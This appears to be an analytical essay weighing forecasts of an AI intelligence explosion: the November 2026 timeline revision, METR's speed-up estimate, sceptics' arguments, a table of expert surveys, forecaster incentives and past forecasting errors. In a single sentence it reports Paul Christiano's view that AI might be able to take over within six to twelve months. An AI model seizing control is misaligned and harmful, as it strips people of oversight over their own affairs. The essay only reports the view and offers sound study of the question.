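The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than exchange it for a team of the best humans in the world. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast among them, with even odds of this happening before 2029. In November, they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better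 than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason. Its figures (a doubled pace, with 80% of the increase due to AI) imply that AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's model.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods largely extrapolate from the same recent period and much of the data comes from Anthropic. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the model that match the observed figure of 1.7. This filtering assumes that the model and the observation are both right. Under the model, however, the observation had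 less than a one in 25 chance, which may mean that progress is faster than expected or that the model or the observation is wrong. Lifland and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

The 1.7 figure is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.1. The low end matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues use for May 2026, so there may have been no jump since the spring.

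Other forecasters moved in the same direction that month. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *'I was seriously wrong'*. To the extent that these revisions all respond to METR's assessment, they are not independent evidence.

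### The sceptics

Sceptics tend not to give probabilities. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the intelligence explosion a speculative hypothesis that sixty years of research have failed to confirm. He argues that attempts at self-improvement have produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, that people created every major new design, and that progress has followed smooth curves with no sign of a take-off.

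His graphs are weaker than his argument. He calculated the smooth curve from the growth of computing power using a known scaling law, not from measured performance, so it could not have shown a sudden acceleration even if there had been one. A second graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But no model can score above 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

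One of El Louadi's objections has held up better. He says that companies have made progress by using ever larger inputs, whereas a self-sustaining loop should need less human effort for each gain. The acceleration at Anthropic happened while the industry was still adding staff and chips, so it does not refute this objection.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. This is a strong reason to doubt that all technology will soon advance ten times as fast, but a weaker reason to doubt an explosion confined to AI research, since an AI company can start using its own new model the day it is ready.

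| Source | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | When will machines match a typical human in most professions? | Even odds by 2040–2050 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | When will machines be able to do almost every human task? | Even odds by 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply? | Even odds by 2047 |
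| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | Even odds by 2116 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | 53% chose "about even chance" or higher |
| Forethought | March 2025 | Will software progress keep accelerating after full automation, with fixed hardware and no intervention? | 30–60% |
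| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | 2025 | Will software alone compress several years of AI progress into less than one? | About 60% for over three years, 20% for over ten |
| Field and colleagues | Aug–Sept 2025 | Is automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks? | 20 of 25 said yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Will AI beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown? | 35–65% |
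| Sentinel, in Croxton | Nov 2026 | When will superhuman AI arrive? | About 2028 |

Only three of these rows are about an intelligence explosion itself. The others are about when AI will reach some level of capability or how dangerous its progress might be. The November forecast comes close to describing an explosion, because it puts at most about a year between a superhuman AI researcher and a system that beats experts at nearly everything.

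### Who answers, and what they have at stake

People who believe an explosion is near are more likely to work on it, and therefore to answer questions about it. Field and colleagues found seven of their interviewees by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion". Some company researchers told them that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group, but most of its respondents were experts in some part of machine learning, with no particular skill at forecasting.

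Most groups also have something to gain from the answer they give. AI companies need investors, who like rapid progress. Academics depend on reviewers and may lose standing if they sound credulous. The AI Futures Project wants a pause, and an early date makes a pause look urgent. El Louadi thinks talk of superintelligence distracts from the power of large technology companies, so a high probability would weaken his case.

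Organizations don't always publish the claims that would seem to serve these interests. The public version of Anthropic's risk report gave a more cautious account of AI's effect on research than the private version did. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later for a while, although this made its best-known scenario look premature.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2023 respondents badly underestimated AI in mathematics. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems within 27 years, or by about 2050. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more of their answers (91) fell under computer and mathematical work than under any other category. Three years later, AI was writing most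 of the code at the leading AI companies.

Skilled forecasters did no better on one of the clearest tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters" with excellent records on other subjects gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars does not transfer easily to AI.

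Other forecasts were too early, such as Good's date of 1978. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. Hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists long after 2021. Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 11 of 32 specific tasks moved later, even though AI progressed rapidly that year.

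The other 21 milestones moved earlier, and the average change was only one year, but the date for high-level machine intelligence moved by thirteen years. If respondents had based that date on the nearer milestones, the two changes should have been much closer in size. Changes in the date for high-level machine intelligence may therefore reflect the general mood among researchers more than new evidence about particular abilities.

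The recent errors suggest that experts underestimate how well AI does work that a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, and overestimate how quickly it takes over work that depends on hospitals, factories and customers. Much of AI research is work that a computer can check, which is a reason to be wary of forecasts that AI won't be able to do it for a long time. But none of these cases tested whether automated research would keep speeding up, and forecasters have no track record on that question.

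The November forecasts will be easy to check. If companies still want their best human researchers at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues will have predicted too fast a pace, unless a deliberate slowdown has prevented a proper test of their forecast.
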